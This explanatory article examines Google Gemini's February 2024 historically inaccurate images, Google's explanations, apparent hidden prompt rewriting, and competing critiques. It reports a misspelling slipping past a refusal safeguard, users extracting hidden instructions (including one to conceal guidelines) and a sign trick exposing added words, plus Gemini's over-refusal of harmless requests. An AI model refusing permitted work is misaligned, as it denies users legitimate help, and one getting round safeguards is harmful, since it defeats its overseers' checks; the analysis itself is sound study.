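# Google Gemini's inaccurate historical images of 2024 and the three readings of what went wrong

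## What Gemini drew in February 2024 and how Google responded

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures that gave historical figures and groups the wrong race or sex. They included American founders who were Black, Asian or Native American, a female pope, and German soldiers of 1943 who were Black men and Asian women. Gemini also refused many requests for pictures of white people. Within about two days of the first widely read complaints, Google switched off Gemini's ability to draw people. Paying customers got it back after six months, and most other users after about a year.

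The feature was three weeks old at the time. Google announced it on 1 February 2024, the date on *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024), its post for readers in the Middle East and North Africa. Users of the chatbot, then still called Bard, could in most countries type a description in English (a "prompt") and get a free picture made by the text-to-image model Imagen 2. Google's main launch post, *Bard's latest updates*, promised "wide-ranging visuals" and listed filters against violent or sexual content and against images of named people. It did not mention race or historical accuracy. On 8 February, Google renamed the chatbot Gemini and added a paid version at $20 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

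Google had been slow to offer such a tool to the public. The researchers who built the first Imagen warned in a 2022 technical paper about "social and cultural exclusion and bias", and the company held back a public demonstration partly for that reason. According to the Associated Press (2024), the success of ChatGPT then set off a race to release products.

### The images and the refusals

Complaints about Gemini's images built up on the social network X around Tuesday 20 February. In *Google admits Gemini is ‘missing the mark’ with image generation*, Schoon traced the dispute to a post with four requests, for an Australian, an American, a British and a German woman. All four results showed women with darker skin. A former Google employee who posted similar results wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist.

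None of those pictures was strictly false. *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson's article in The Verge, points out that every country on the list has women of colour and that the women in the pictures do not exist. The pattern across the pictures was odd, though. Other users, many of them on the political right, soon asked for pictures of historical people, which can be plainly wrong.

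In one viral post, an account asked Gemini for a portrait of a Founding Father of America. The Washington Post (2024) described the result as four men in colonial dress: a Native American in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin. The same account asked for a Viking and got a non-white man and a Black woman. Its request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got what looked like three women of colour and an Asian American man, which Gemini's accompanying text described as "diverse". The first woman to serve in the Senate was white and served in 1922.

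The most widely shared picture was of German soldiers. A user asked for a German soldier in 1943, and Gemini refused. When he repeated the request with "soldier" misspelt, The New York Times reported, he got several people of colour in German uniform. A colleague of Robertson's made a similar request in the mobile app and got a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. So Gemini did have a safeguard for this subject, but a misspelling was apparently enough to bypass it.

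Some of these pictures are more inaccurate than others. A Black woman could not have served in the Senate in 1850, and the Catholic Church bars women from the papacy. But The Washington Post noted that several cardinals then seen as possible successors to Pope Francis were Black Africans, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, though a Black Viking is still unlikely.

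The refusals drew as much anger as the pictures. The New York Times reported that users who asked for a Chinese couple or a Black couple got one, while those who asked for a white couple were told that Gemini could not generate people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones". Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* described the outlet's own tests. Gemini refused every request for a picture of a white person and gave a short lecture on stereotypes. It also refused to show a Black person, but offered images celebrating the achievements of Black people instead. When the reporters asked for the same celebration of white people, Gemini's reply called the request a risk to balance in the media. Requests involving Native Americans and Asians raised no difficulty. Researchers use the term over-refusal when a system declines a harmless request because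 it treats the request as sensitive. Gemini's over-refusal also varied by race, which is harder to explain as general caution.

Nobody outside Google knows how often any of this happened. Almost all the evidence consists of screenshots that users chose to post, and the Associated Press could not verify the prompts behind the best-known ones. Several newsrooms produced examples themselves, so the fault was real, but reporters' results were mixed. Robertson's request for "the Founding Fathers" on 21 February returned group portraits of almost exclusively white men. Gemini also drew white people when a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, among others. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* urged some scepticism about the wider claims, since its reporter could not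 reproduce them and other journalists had been refused images of both Black and white subjects. However, Google promised an immediate fix on 21 February, so some testers may have used a system that its engineers had already begun to change.

### Google's explanation

Google at first partly defended Gemini's images. On Wednesday 21 February Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, conceded "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and wrote that Google was working on them. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, quoted the rest of his reasoning. Krawczyk wrote that Google designs its image tools "to reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts such as a person walking a dog. Historical requests had "more nuance to them", he wrote, and Google would adjust for that. Google said in a statement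 the same day that the wide range of people in Gemini's pictures was generally a good thing but was "missing the mark here".

Elon Musk, who owns X and runs a competing AI company, denounced Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", and the New York Post put one of the images on its front page. On the morning of Thursday 22 February, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people and promised an improved version "soon".

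The fullest official account came the next day from Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine and several other businesses. Raghavan (2024) apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* for images that were "inaccurate or even offensive". He wrote that someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people, because Gemini's users live all over the world, but that someone who asks for a Black teacher, a white veterinarian or people in a particular historical setting should get exactly that.

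Raghavan then gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so the model overcompensated. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some prompts outright, "wrongly interpreting some very anodyne prompts as sensitive". He said that together these problems produced the embarrassing results.

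Raghavan's account fits the evidence but is incomplete. The first cause is consistent with the images of senators and soldiers, and the second with the refusals. But he named no specific image and did not say what the "tuning" consisted of. Reporters and outside experts had to work out that a hidden step probably rewrote users' requests before Imagen 2 received them. Excess caution alone also doesn't explain why a request for a white family failed when the same request for a Black family succeeded, since a model that was merely too cautious about race should have refused both.

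Raghavan also warned that Gemini would still "occasionally generate embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results". Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that this disappointed him. He argued that accurate or inoffensive results ought to be "a fairly low bar" for a company with Google's data and experience in search.

By the following week, users had found problems in Gemini's text as well as its pictures. It would not give a clear answer when they asked it to compare Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. On the evening of Tuesday 27 February, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to his staff about both problems in a memo that Semafor published in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024). He was blunter than Raghavan, writing that some responses had "shown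 bias", whereas Google had earlier spoken of inaccuracy. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults before the public does.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin was more candid. Fortune (2024) reported on 4 March that he blamed the image failures on a lack of thorough testing. He also said that Google did not yet know why its model "leans left in many cases", and that nobody had intended it. People went on to dispute whether it was unintended.

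### When images of people came back

On 28 August 2024, six months after saying the feature would return "soon", Google announced that Gemini would again draw people, using a new model, Imagen 3. Subscribers on the paid and business plans got access first, and only in English. In its announcement, *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better sets of test prompts, red-teaming and "clear product principles". It continued to bar photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and very violent or sexual scenes.

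In the announcement, Google did not mention race, history or the events of February. It also did not explain whether it had removed, narrowed or replaced the old tuning, and it included no test results that would let an outsider judge.

Free users still could not make images of people in October 2024, as PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) noted. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported the feature's arrival on the first free accounts, apparently in February 2025, about a year after the pause.

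### The share price

Writers often cited the stock market to show how badly Google had stumbled. In *Google's Culture of Fear*, an attack on the company's management in the online publication Pirate Wires, Solana wrote that frightened investors had wiped over $70 billion off Google's value. The figure comes from Monday 26 February, when shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by up to 4.4% and MarketWatch put the loss at more than $70 billion, according to Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. *Alphabet, Google’s parent company, faces $90 billion market value fall* (Dan-Awoh, 2024) reported a drop of 4.5%, or about $90 billion, for the same day.

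The size of the fall in Alphabet's shares depends on the dates used. Around the market's opening that Monday, the shares were down only about 1.5% over five days. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* cited Dow Jones data from a few days later, which put the fall since the pause at 5.4%, or $96.9 billion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 0.3% over the same period, so the fall was specific to Alphabet.

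Even so, the sell-off does not measure what the pictures cost Alphabet. Solana himself linked it to a wider fear that Gemini was worse than its competitors and that AI threatened Google's search business. The loss was also brief, and the share price shows no lasting damage from the affair. On 9 April Alphabet closed at a record $158.14, about 14% above its close on 26 February, according to figures in *Google nears $2 trillion valuation as stock hits all-time high* (Dan-Awoh, 2024). In April 2026 the company was worth $4.4 trillion (Fortune, 2026).

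### Three groups of commentators

Three main groups soon disagreed about what had gone wrong. AI ethics researchers thought Google's aim of producing more varied pictures was reasonable, but that it had not considered when variety makes sense. AI safety writers thought Google could not reliably make its own system do what the company wanted. Conservative critics thought the politics of Google's staff were built into a product that the company presented as neutral.

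Outsiders easily confuse the first two groups, because both criticise AI companies and ask for more testing. AI ethics deals mainly with harms that AI does to people now, such as bias and discrimination. In a typical finding, a Washington Post investigation showed that another image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States were white. The ethics researcher wants to know who is harmed by such a picture and who took part in the company's decision on how to correct it.

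AI safety, in the sense used here, is mainly about whether developers can get increasingly capable systems to pursue the goals people intend, and what happens if they cannot. On this view, an image of a Black senator in 1850 does little harm in itself, but researchers worry about the same gap between instruction and result in a far more powerful system. Some people work on both sets of problems, but the fields prioritize different harms and have often competed for attention.

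The word "safety" adds to the confusion because companies also use it for their content rules. Solana's sources at Google described the system for diversifying images as part of a "safety" architecture, and Popular Science attributed to "safety researchers" the view that companies must tune their models against bias. Both were describing work whose subject is AI ethics.

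## How hidden changes to users' requests produced the images

Google had a practical reason to widen the range of people in Gemini's pictures. When a request doesn't specify someone's race or sex, an image model still has to draw a particular face, and it usually draws the type of person most common in its training data, a tendency called default bias.

Developers counter it with diversity interventions, which are instructions or training that widen the range of people a model draws. Gemini's intervention was probably prompt rewriting, a hidden step in which a language model changes the user's request before the image model receives it.

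### Why developers intervene

Image models' default bias is large and goes beyond reproducing real disparities. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked the image model Stable Diffusion for "a photo of the face of" people in ten occupations, made 100 pictures for each, and compared them with US labour statistics. By their count, 99% of the pictured software developers were white, against 56% of those in the US workforce. Every pictured nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was a woman. Prestige seemed to matter too. In the United States, a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white, but the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white.

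The sorting method was crude. Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP, a component of Stable Diffusion that turns images into lists of numbers, and checked whether each image's list was closest to the average for photographs of white, Black or Asian people. The method had no category for Latinos and relied on part of the model being tested. Still, sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 43 percentage points.

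In *Stable Bias*, a 2023 conference paper, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues avoided labeling individual pictures by race. They made 2,040 pictures from 68 descriptions that named a gender and an ethnicity, and used an algorithm to sort the pictures into 24 groups by appearance. Then they had three systems draw people in 146 professions and checked which group each new picture resembled. One group, made up mostly of pictures from requests for white men, accounted for 40% of the pictures of professions.

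OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced the least varied pictures of the three systems. Luccioni and colleagues looked at the fifth of professions with the highest share of Black workers. Black people held 22% of those jobs, but only 4.5% of DALL-E 2's pictures fell into the groups associated with Black people. For an early version of Stable Diffusion, the figure was 17%. In professions where women held about 47% of the jobs, only 6% of DALL-E 2's pictures resembled the groups associated with women.

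The problem persists in newer models. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 pictures from four generations of Stable Diffusion and found that the models drew too few women, on average 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the workforce. Even in occupations historically associated with women, 58% of the pictures showed men. This seems inconsistent with Bianchi and colleagues' finding that the pictures of nurses all showed women. The two studies used different lists of jobs and different software to classify faces, so the exact figures depend a good deal on the method.

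Google's models still have strong defaults when a prompt doesn't specify race or gender. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial models for "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", using each prompt 400 times per model. An automatic classifier labelled 96.4% of the 3,200 faces white. It labelled none of the 1,600 faces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Black or Asian. Google's model drew women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71% of the time.

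"White" covers a fairly broad range of skin tones here, since a separate measurement found many medium ones in Google's pictures. Balestri also accessed the models through their APIs. The Gemini app may add its own steps, so its users may have seen different images.

A developer could instead correct the training data, but that is expensive and can backfire. Luccioni and colleagues note that when OpenAI filtered explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2's training data, the bias got worse. Adding words to the user's request is much cheaper and doesn't require changing the image model.

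Rewording requests only partly counters stereotypes in the images. Stable Diffusion generated a wider range of software developers when Bianchi and colleagues added "from diverse cultures" to their requests. But when they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had dark skin.

### OpenAI's earlier fixes

OpenAI had used hidden rewriting since July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a "new technique" for requests that describe a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. OpenAI reported that with the technique, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it did not explain how the technique worked.

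Users discovered the hidden changes the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished request "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian".

The trick works because the system joins the user's words and the developer's words into a single line of text. If the user stops at "a person holding a sign that says" and the system adds "black", the image model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and may paint the word on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a stick figure in front of a sign and got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that image models of the time rarely drew readable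 words unless the words were in the request, so the caption is unlikely to have appeared by chance.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" requests, "with weights based on the world's population".

OpenAI's public description of this rule included no exception for history, a gap that matters for Gemini. The rule applies when a request contains no word for race or gender, which is true of "pope" and "Founding Father" as well as "CEO". A system that applied it literally would vary race and gender in images of all three.

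The evidence on how well the fix worked is mixed. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 drew a range of skin tones for occupations, though "a happy couple" still produced only images of a man and a woman. *Stable Bias* reported its poor scores later, in 2023, but could not determine whether OpenAI was altering the requests used in the study. Offert and Phan complained that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". That accurately describes the mechanism, since the image model is unchanged and the result depends on which words the system adds and when.

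For DALL-E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI used ChatGPT to rewrite requests. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT expands a short request into a detailed one and sends that to the image model. Early testers had received images that mostly showed white, young and female people, so OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions to describe more varied people when a request left such details out. OpenAI separately tested whether ChatGPT changed the requests it should and how it distributed race and gender among them.

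OpenAI also warned that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human, a fault OpenAI called "over-grounding". This closely resembles what went wrong at Google, and OpenAI had described it publicly four months before Gemini's feature launched.

OpenAI also tried using a second language model to rewrite requests that ChatGPT had already rewritten. With a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as the second model, the score on OpenAI's internal test rose from 64.0 to 77.1, though these scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI launched without the second model because it added delay and complexity. Google may have chosen a design similar to the one OpenAI left out.

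### Gemini's reported pipeline

The most detailed account of Gemini's own system comes from Solana, who relied on unnamed people close to the project. He gave it as a rough outline:

1. A user asks for a picture in the chat window, and Gemini's chat model recognises that the request is for an image.
2. The chat model passes the request to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite requests in line with Google's diversity rules.
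3. The smaller model writes several versions. "Show me an auto mechanic" turns into an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman with a wrench, a Native American in a hard hat, and so on.
4. The image model checks these versions against content rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people.
5. It draws the pictures, checks them against the content rules again and returns them to the user.

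According to Solana, Google trained the smaller model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to change an existing model's behavior with little computation. A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weights, and ordinary retraining changes all of them. With LoRA, engineers leave the original grid W unchanged and train two thin grids, B and A, whose product they add to it, so the model runs on W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096) together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training is therefore fast, and engineers can easily swap the added grids in and out.

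The training examples were synthetic. A third language model wrote them while following Google's full diversity text, a "preamble" several pages long.

If Solana's sources were right, this arrangement could explain how a sensible policy produced absurd pictures. The smaller model would have learned the policy from examples of rewritten requests, and may never have received the preamble itself. If the preamble made an exception for historical subjects, the smaller model would have learned it only if the examples included enough historical requests that the third model had left unchanged. Examples mostly about mechanics, doctors and dog-walkers would have taught it to vary the people in historical requests too. This is a guess, since Solana did not report what the examples contained.

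His account is technically plausible and fits the pictures. But he is a hostile critic who relied on anonymous sources, and he did not publish the preamble.

### What users extracted

Other evidence came from people who tried to get Gemini to reveal the hidden text. The Dispatch quoted an instruction that the system apparently added to every image request. It was written in the first person, as if by the user, and asked Gemini to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so". It also asked that all groups be "represented equally" and that Gemini not reveal the guidelines.

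If the wording is genuine, it explains a lot about the images. The phrase "If I forgot" has the same gap as OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 2, since it also applies when someone asks for a pope without naming an ethnicity. The instruction covers every picture that includes people, with no exception for historical scenes. The word "equally" also sets a different target from OpenAI's. A system that aims for equal shares for every group will draw small groups far more often than their share of any country's population, which may be why Native Americans appeared so often in the viral pictures.

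The wording may not be genuine, though, because a chatbot pressed about its instructions can invent an answer. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any Worse* describes an engineer who asked Gemini for leprechauns and then asked whether it had added anything to his request. After some prodding, Gemini replied that it had added words such as "diverse", "South Asian" and "non-binary". The Daily Wire called this "incontrovertible proof", but it is much weaker evidence than that, since a language model has no reliable access to what other parts of the system do.

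A user coaxed a similar description out of Gemini, but reporters were more cautious about it in an article archived in the AI Incident Database. They treated it as a claim, though one that matched how developers usually write such instructions. They had noticed a similar method in Meta's image generator two months earlier.

The sign trick is better evidence than a chatbot's answer about itself. Commenters said in February 2024 that it worked on Gemini too. By one account, when asked for a medieval English king "with a sign that says", Gemini wrote the added ethnicity on the king's sign. If that's right, it also counts against the rival explanation that Google left requests alone, generated many pictures and showed users only the most varied ones. Selecting pictures would not put extra words on a sign. But this evidence is second-hand, and Google never confirmed it as OpenAI had for DALL-E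 2.

Experts reached the same conclusion from the pictures. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stable Bias* and used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, suggested in The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) that Google might be adding hidden terms to requests, changing "portrait of a chef" to "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions. Thao Phan, who had studied the DALL-E 2 fix, was more cautious, writing in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* that nobody outside Google could be certain Gemini rewrote requests, but that the pictures gave "some pretty strong hints".

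The parts of this explanation therefore have very different support:

| Claim about Gemini in February 2024 | Standing |
|---|---|
| Imagen 2 drew the pictures | Google confirmed it |
| Google tuned the feature to show a range of people | Google confirmed it |
| The tuning failed to allow for cases that should not show a range | Google confirmed it |
| A language model rewrote requests before Imagen 2 received them | Solana reported it, and outside experts inferred it |
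| The rewriter was a separate, smaller model that Google trained with LoRA on synthetic examples | Solana reported it |
| The rewriter wrote several versions of each request | Solana reported it, and the mixed sets of pictures fit |
| The hidden instruction asked for all groups "equally" | The Dispatch reported it, without confirmation from Google |
| Added words showed up on signs | Users reported it |

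The first three rows come from Raghavan's post. Google has since openly described request rewriting in other products. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a manual for business customers, describes a language model that adds detail to requests for Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. The feature is on by default, but customers can turn it off, and they can see the rewritten text if their request was shorter than 30 words. The manual says the purpose is better pictures and does not cover Imagen 2, so it does not establish what Gemini did in February 2024.

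Rewriting also does not explain the refusals. Someone who asks for a white couple has not "forgotten" to name an ethnicity, so the extracted instruction would not apply. The content checks in Solana's outline do not mention race. Some other part of the system must have refused those requests, most likely the chat model, whose excessive caution was the second cause Google gave.

### A worked example

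A simple calculation shows how easily such a rule goes wrong. The numbers are assumed for illustration because Google has not published how Gemini chose ethnicities.

Suppose a user asks for "a German soldier in 1943" and the system returns four pictures. For each picture, the rewriter picks one of five ethnicities (white, Black, East Asian, South Asian or Native American) with equal probability, independently of the other three. Each soldier has a 0.8 chance of not being white, so the chance that none of the four is white is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance that exactly one is white is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, also about 41%. The chance that all four are white is 1 in 625.

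If the rewriter also makes half of the soldiers women, the chance that a picture shows a white man falls to 0.1, and the chance that a set of four shows none is 0.9⁴, or 66%.

Now suppose the rewriter has to give the soldier in each of the four pictures a different ethnicity. It uses four of the five ethnicities, so a white soldier appears at most once. One set in five has no white soldier, and in every set at least three of the four soldiers are wrong.

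The real pictures fit both versions. The German soldiers in The Verge included one white man, and the viral Founding Fathers included none. Over many requests the two versions would give different results, since independent choices produce two or more white soldiers in 18% of sets and the other rule never does. But people shared only the most absurd results, so the screenshots cannot show which version is closer to the truth.

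Different proportions would not have helped, because the mistake is to choose the race of a German soldier in 1943 at random. OpenAI said that it weighted its additions by the world's population. If white people made up 15% of the options, another assumed figure, 52% of the sets would have no white soldier.

Under a better rule, the rewriter would first check whether the request or its setting already determines the person's ethnicity. "A white veterinarian" states it. In "a German soldier in 1943", the setting determines it, so the rewriter would add nothing and the image model would use its default, which in this case is accurate. "A firefighter" leaves ethnicity open, so the rewriter could vary the people freely.

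Adobe's image tool had a partial version of this rule. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, it showed people of the ethnicities common in the user's region unless the request named an ethnicity. This would have handled the request for a white veterinarian. But an American who asked for the German soldier would still have got a mix of people typical of the United States, because that request doesn't name an ethnicity. A simple program can search a request for the word "white", but it needs historical information to treat a US senator in 1850 differently from one in 2024.

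## The ethics researchers' reading: a diversity fix without regard to context

Some of the people who mocked Gemini's pictures blamed the field of AI ethics, since its research on default bias had clearly inspired Google's rule. A week after the pause, the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell replied in a TIME essay, *Ethical AI Isn’t to Blame for Google’s Gemini Debacle* (2024). She argued that Google had applied only part of what the field teaches, and that applying the rest would have caught the errors in the pictures of popes and soldiers.

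### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell begins by arguing that, before release, developers should ask how people will use and misuse a system, and how to make it as helpful as possible in each setting. This approach, called foreseeable-use analysis, involves listing who will use a system, for what, and what could go wrong in each case. It is easy to foresee that some people will ask an image generator for scenes from history.

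Gemini seems to have treated all of these uses alike. The same rule widened the range of people shown whether a user asked for a doctor or a pope. Mitchell argues that if Google had analysed the uses first, it might have built components to check each request before generating an image. These would determine whether the user wants a historical image or a varied range of people, and whether the request is ambiguous or malicious. She blames the same omission for the AI-generated pornography of Taylor Swift that had recently spread online. That case has nothing to do with diversity, so her criticism of the missing step in development would apply to a company with any politics.

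She credits Google's developers with foreseeing that the model would draw too many white people in neutral or flattering scenes, and thinks they probably added a component to show darker skin. She suspects they missed the opposite danger because it had received less publicity. Everyone at Google could picture a scandal about bias against Black people, because Google Photos had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015, but no company had yet faced a scandal over images such as Asian Vikings.

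Finally, she argues that the people best at foreseeing how a technology will be used tend to come from social science, cognitive science and the study of how people interact with computers, and that technology companies give them less influence than engineers. She guesses that this happened with Gemini too.

The steps in Mitchell's argument are not equally well supported. Google admitted that its tuning failed to account for cases where images should not show a range of people, which is close to her central charge. Her account of why the developers foresaw one problem and missed the other is a reasonable inference. She calls her claim about power a "guess", and she had left Google three years before the feature launched.

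### The chart of users and uses

Mitchell's essay includes a chart she made years earlier to teach this kind of foresight. She presented it again in *Oversight of AI* (2024), her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September.

Mitchell's chart pairs groups of people with contexts. It divides both users and the people affected by the system into those the developers had in mind and those they didn't. Unintended users include malicious people and ordinary people the developers forgot. Unintended affected people include anyone whose picture is in the training data. Contexts can be intended, unintended or out of scope, and the system will not work at all in those that are out of scope.

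Benefits are most likely in the intended contexts and harms in the unintended ones, although Mitchell notes that unintended contexts can also produce useful inventions. Developers fill in every cell and then look for likely errors in each, especially errors that affect groups who already face discrimination.

The table below applies a simplified version to three requests. The entries are illustrations, not Mitchell's own.

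| Part of the chart | "A doctor" | "A pope" | "A German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user and context | A clinic needs a picture for a leaflet, and a doctor of any sex or ethnicity will do | A pupil needs a pope for a history project | A teacher needs a typical soldier for a worksheet |
| Ordinary user the developers forgot | A museum wants a London doctor of 1850 | A novelist wants a female pope in 2150 | A film-maker wants one of the Indian volunteers who fought for Germany |
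| Malicious user | A fraudster wants a trustworthy face to sell fake pills | A hoaxer wants a convincing photograph of the living pope | A neo-Nazi wants recruiting material |
| Affected people the developers had in mind | Patients who read the leaflet | The pupil's classmates | The teacher's class |
| Affected people they overlooked | Women and Black doctors, if the model never draws them | The living pope, and Catholics whom the hoax deceives | Black and Asian people, whom the picture casts as Hitler's soldiers |
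| Out of scope | The face of a real doctor who left no portrait | The true likeness of a ninth-century pope | Evidence of who actually served |

Gemini's rule works for the clinic and the novelist but not for the pupil, the teacher or the museum. The novelist's case exposes a limit of the method, because the pupil and the novelist could both type "a pope" and no chart can show which of them is typing. Developers can only learn from the chart that the system will have to guess, ask the user or offer both kinds of picture. The soldier is an easier case because the year mostly determines what the picture should show, and a film-maker who wants a rare exception will probably say so.

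Developers who think only about malicious users can take the cruder option of refusing requests. GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race* describes a test in which OpenAI's DALL-E drew American soldiers from the First World War and every earlier conflict, but would not draw any from the Second World War or later. A teacher making a worksheet on D-Day would have got no picture. Gemini's refusal of the correctly spelt request for a German soldier had the same effect.

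Google very probably could have listed these cases in January 2024, which is a harder test of the chart than whether someone can fill it in after the scandal. OpenAI had already warned in print that automatic rewriting can change what a request means, and a tester with no knowledge of social science would have seen the fault after typing "pope" or "Viking" a few times.

Google wasn't the only company to make this mistake. On 1 March, when Gemini's pictures were already widely known, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported that Meta's image generator made the same kind of historical errors. This weakens any explanation that rests on Google's particular staff or history. It also fits Mitchell's broader claim about the industry. Describing its incentives, she told the senators that "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist".

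### Her dismissal from Google

Mitchell's evidence comes partly from her own career. She testified that she joined Google in 2016, started the ethical AI team and hired the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. Promotions and pay rises went to people who launched things, and careful thought about consequences is hard to turn into something that can be launched. So she and her colleagues invented the "model card", a document they could launch, which states a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups.

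The team lost both Gebru and Mitchell in the winter of 2020–21. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a video meeting in which a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract a research paper or take her name off it. The paper, which Mitchell co-wrote, set out the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google fired her over the paper and her criticism of the company's approach to minority hiring, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021). Google maintained that she had resigned. Mitchell defended her, and Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules.

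In her TIME essay, Mitchell overstates the paper's relevance when she describes it as a warning about "exactly these kinds of issues" in text. The paper is mainly about harms such as biased language that models absorb from their training data, which Gemini's developers did foresee, and it doesn't predict that a company would overcorrect. The dismissals are better evidence for her point about power, because they show what happened when ethics researchers got in the way of something Google wanted. But they happened three years earlier in a different part of the company's work, and Mitchell has an obvious interest in concluding that Google needed people like her.

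Solana's account of the pipeline also complicates Mitchell's argument. If Google wrote several pages of diversity instructions and trained a separate model to apply them, somebody who cared about representation had considerable influence over the product. Mitchell could answer that writing rules about diversity and foreseeing how people will use a product are different skills, and that Google gave power to people with the wrong one. This is quite plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google ignored its specialists, lacked them or followed their advice without knowing who reviewed the feature before launch.

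Mitchell told TIME that she worries less about the technology than about the insular culture behind it, which disproportionately excludes women and people of colour. Her essay ends by looking forward to technology executives as diverse as Gemini's pictures. Her point about who works in the industry is the weakest part of her explanation of this episode. Nobody has published the make-up of the Gemini team, and it is hard to see why a more diverse team would have been quicker to notice errors such as female popes.

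### Critics who reject the patch itself

Mitchell thinks a better-informed version of Google's fix could work, but other critics of biased AI doubt the whole approach. In mathbabe's *Google's mistake with Gemini* (2024), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued that Google's real error was to believe that anyone can apply fairness "at scale", with one rule for every case. A lender may reasonably use a credit score to set the interest rate on a loan, she wrote, but it would be absurd to use the same score to decide how many weeks of unemployment benefit someone gets after breaking a leg. Similarly, "diverse" has no definite meaning until someone names a place or a culture.

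O'Neil blamed laziness and the expense of doing the job properly. The second cause is in tension with her main claim, because if Google could have done it properly for more money, then fairness at scale is expensive rather than impossible. That would put her position closer to Mitchell's than it first appears.

Phan called both the models and the remedies "brittle". She was more sympathetic than O'Neil to developers who use patches, because collecting better data has its own ethical problems. Google found this when it tried to improve its facial recognition by offering homeless people with dark skin gift cards for scans of their faces.

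Better training data would address the fault more directly than a rule that adds an ethnicity to every request. A model that learns from many pictures of Black doctors and many photographs of actual German soldiers can draw varied doctors and white soldiers, because it associates different faces with different subjects. The rule erases that difference. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* quotes the journalist John Herrman's description of image generators as "interfaces for summoning stereotypes", and on this view the rule only adds a second stereotype to the first.

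Like the harsher critics, Mitchell wants more than a patch. She asked the Senate to support research into how training data shapes a model's behaviour, and proposed that developers choose training data to match a model's intended uses. She therefore disagrees with those critics mostly about what to do in the meantime. Even with curated data, someone still has to decide what share of the doctors in it should be Black.

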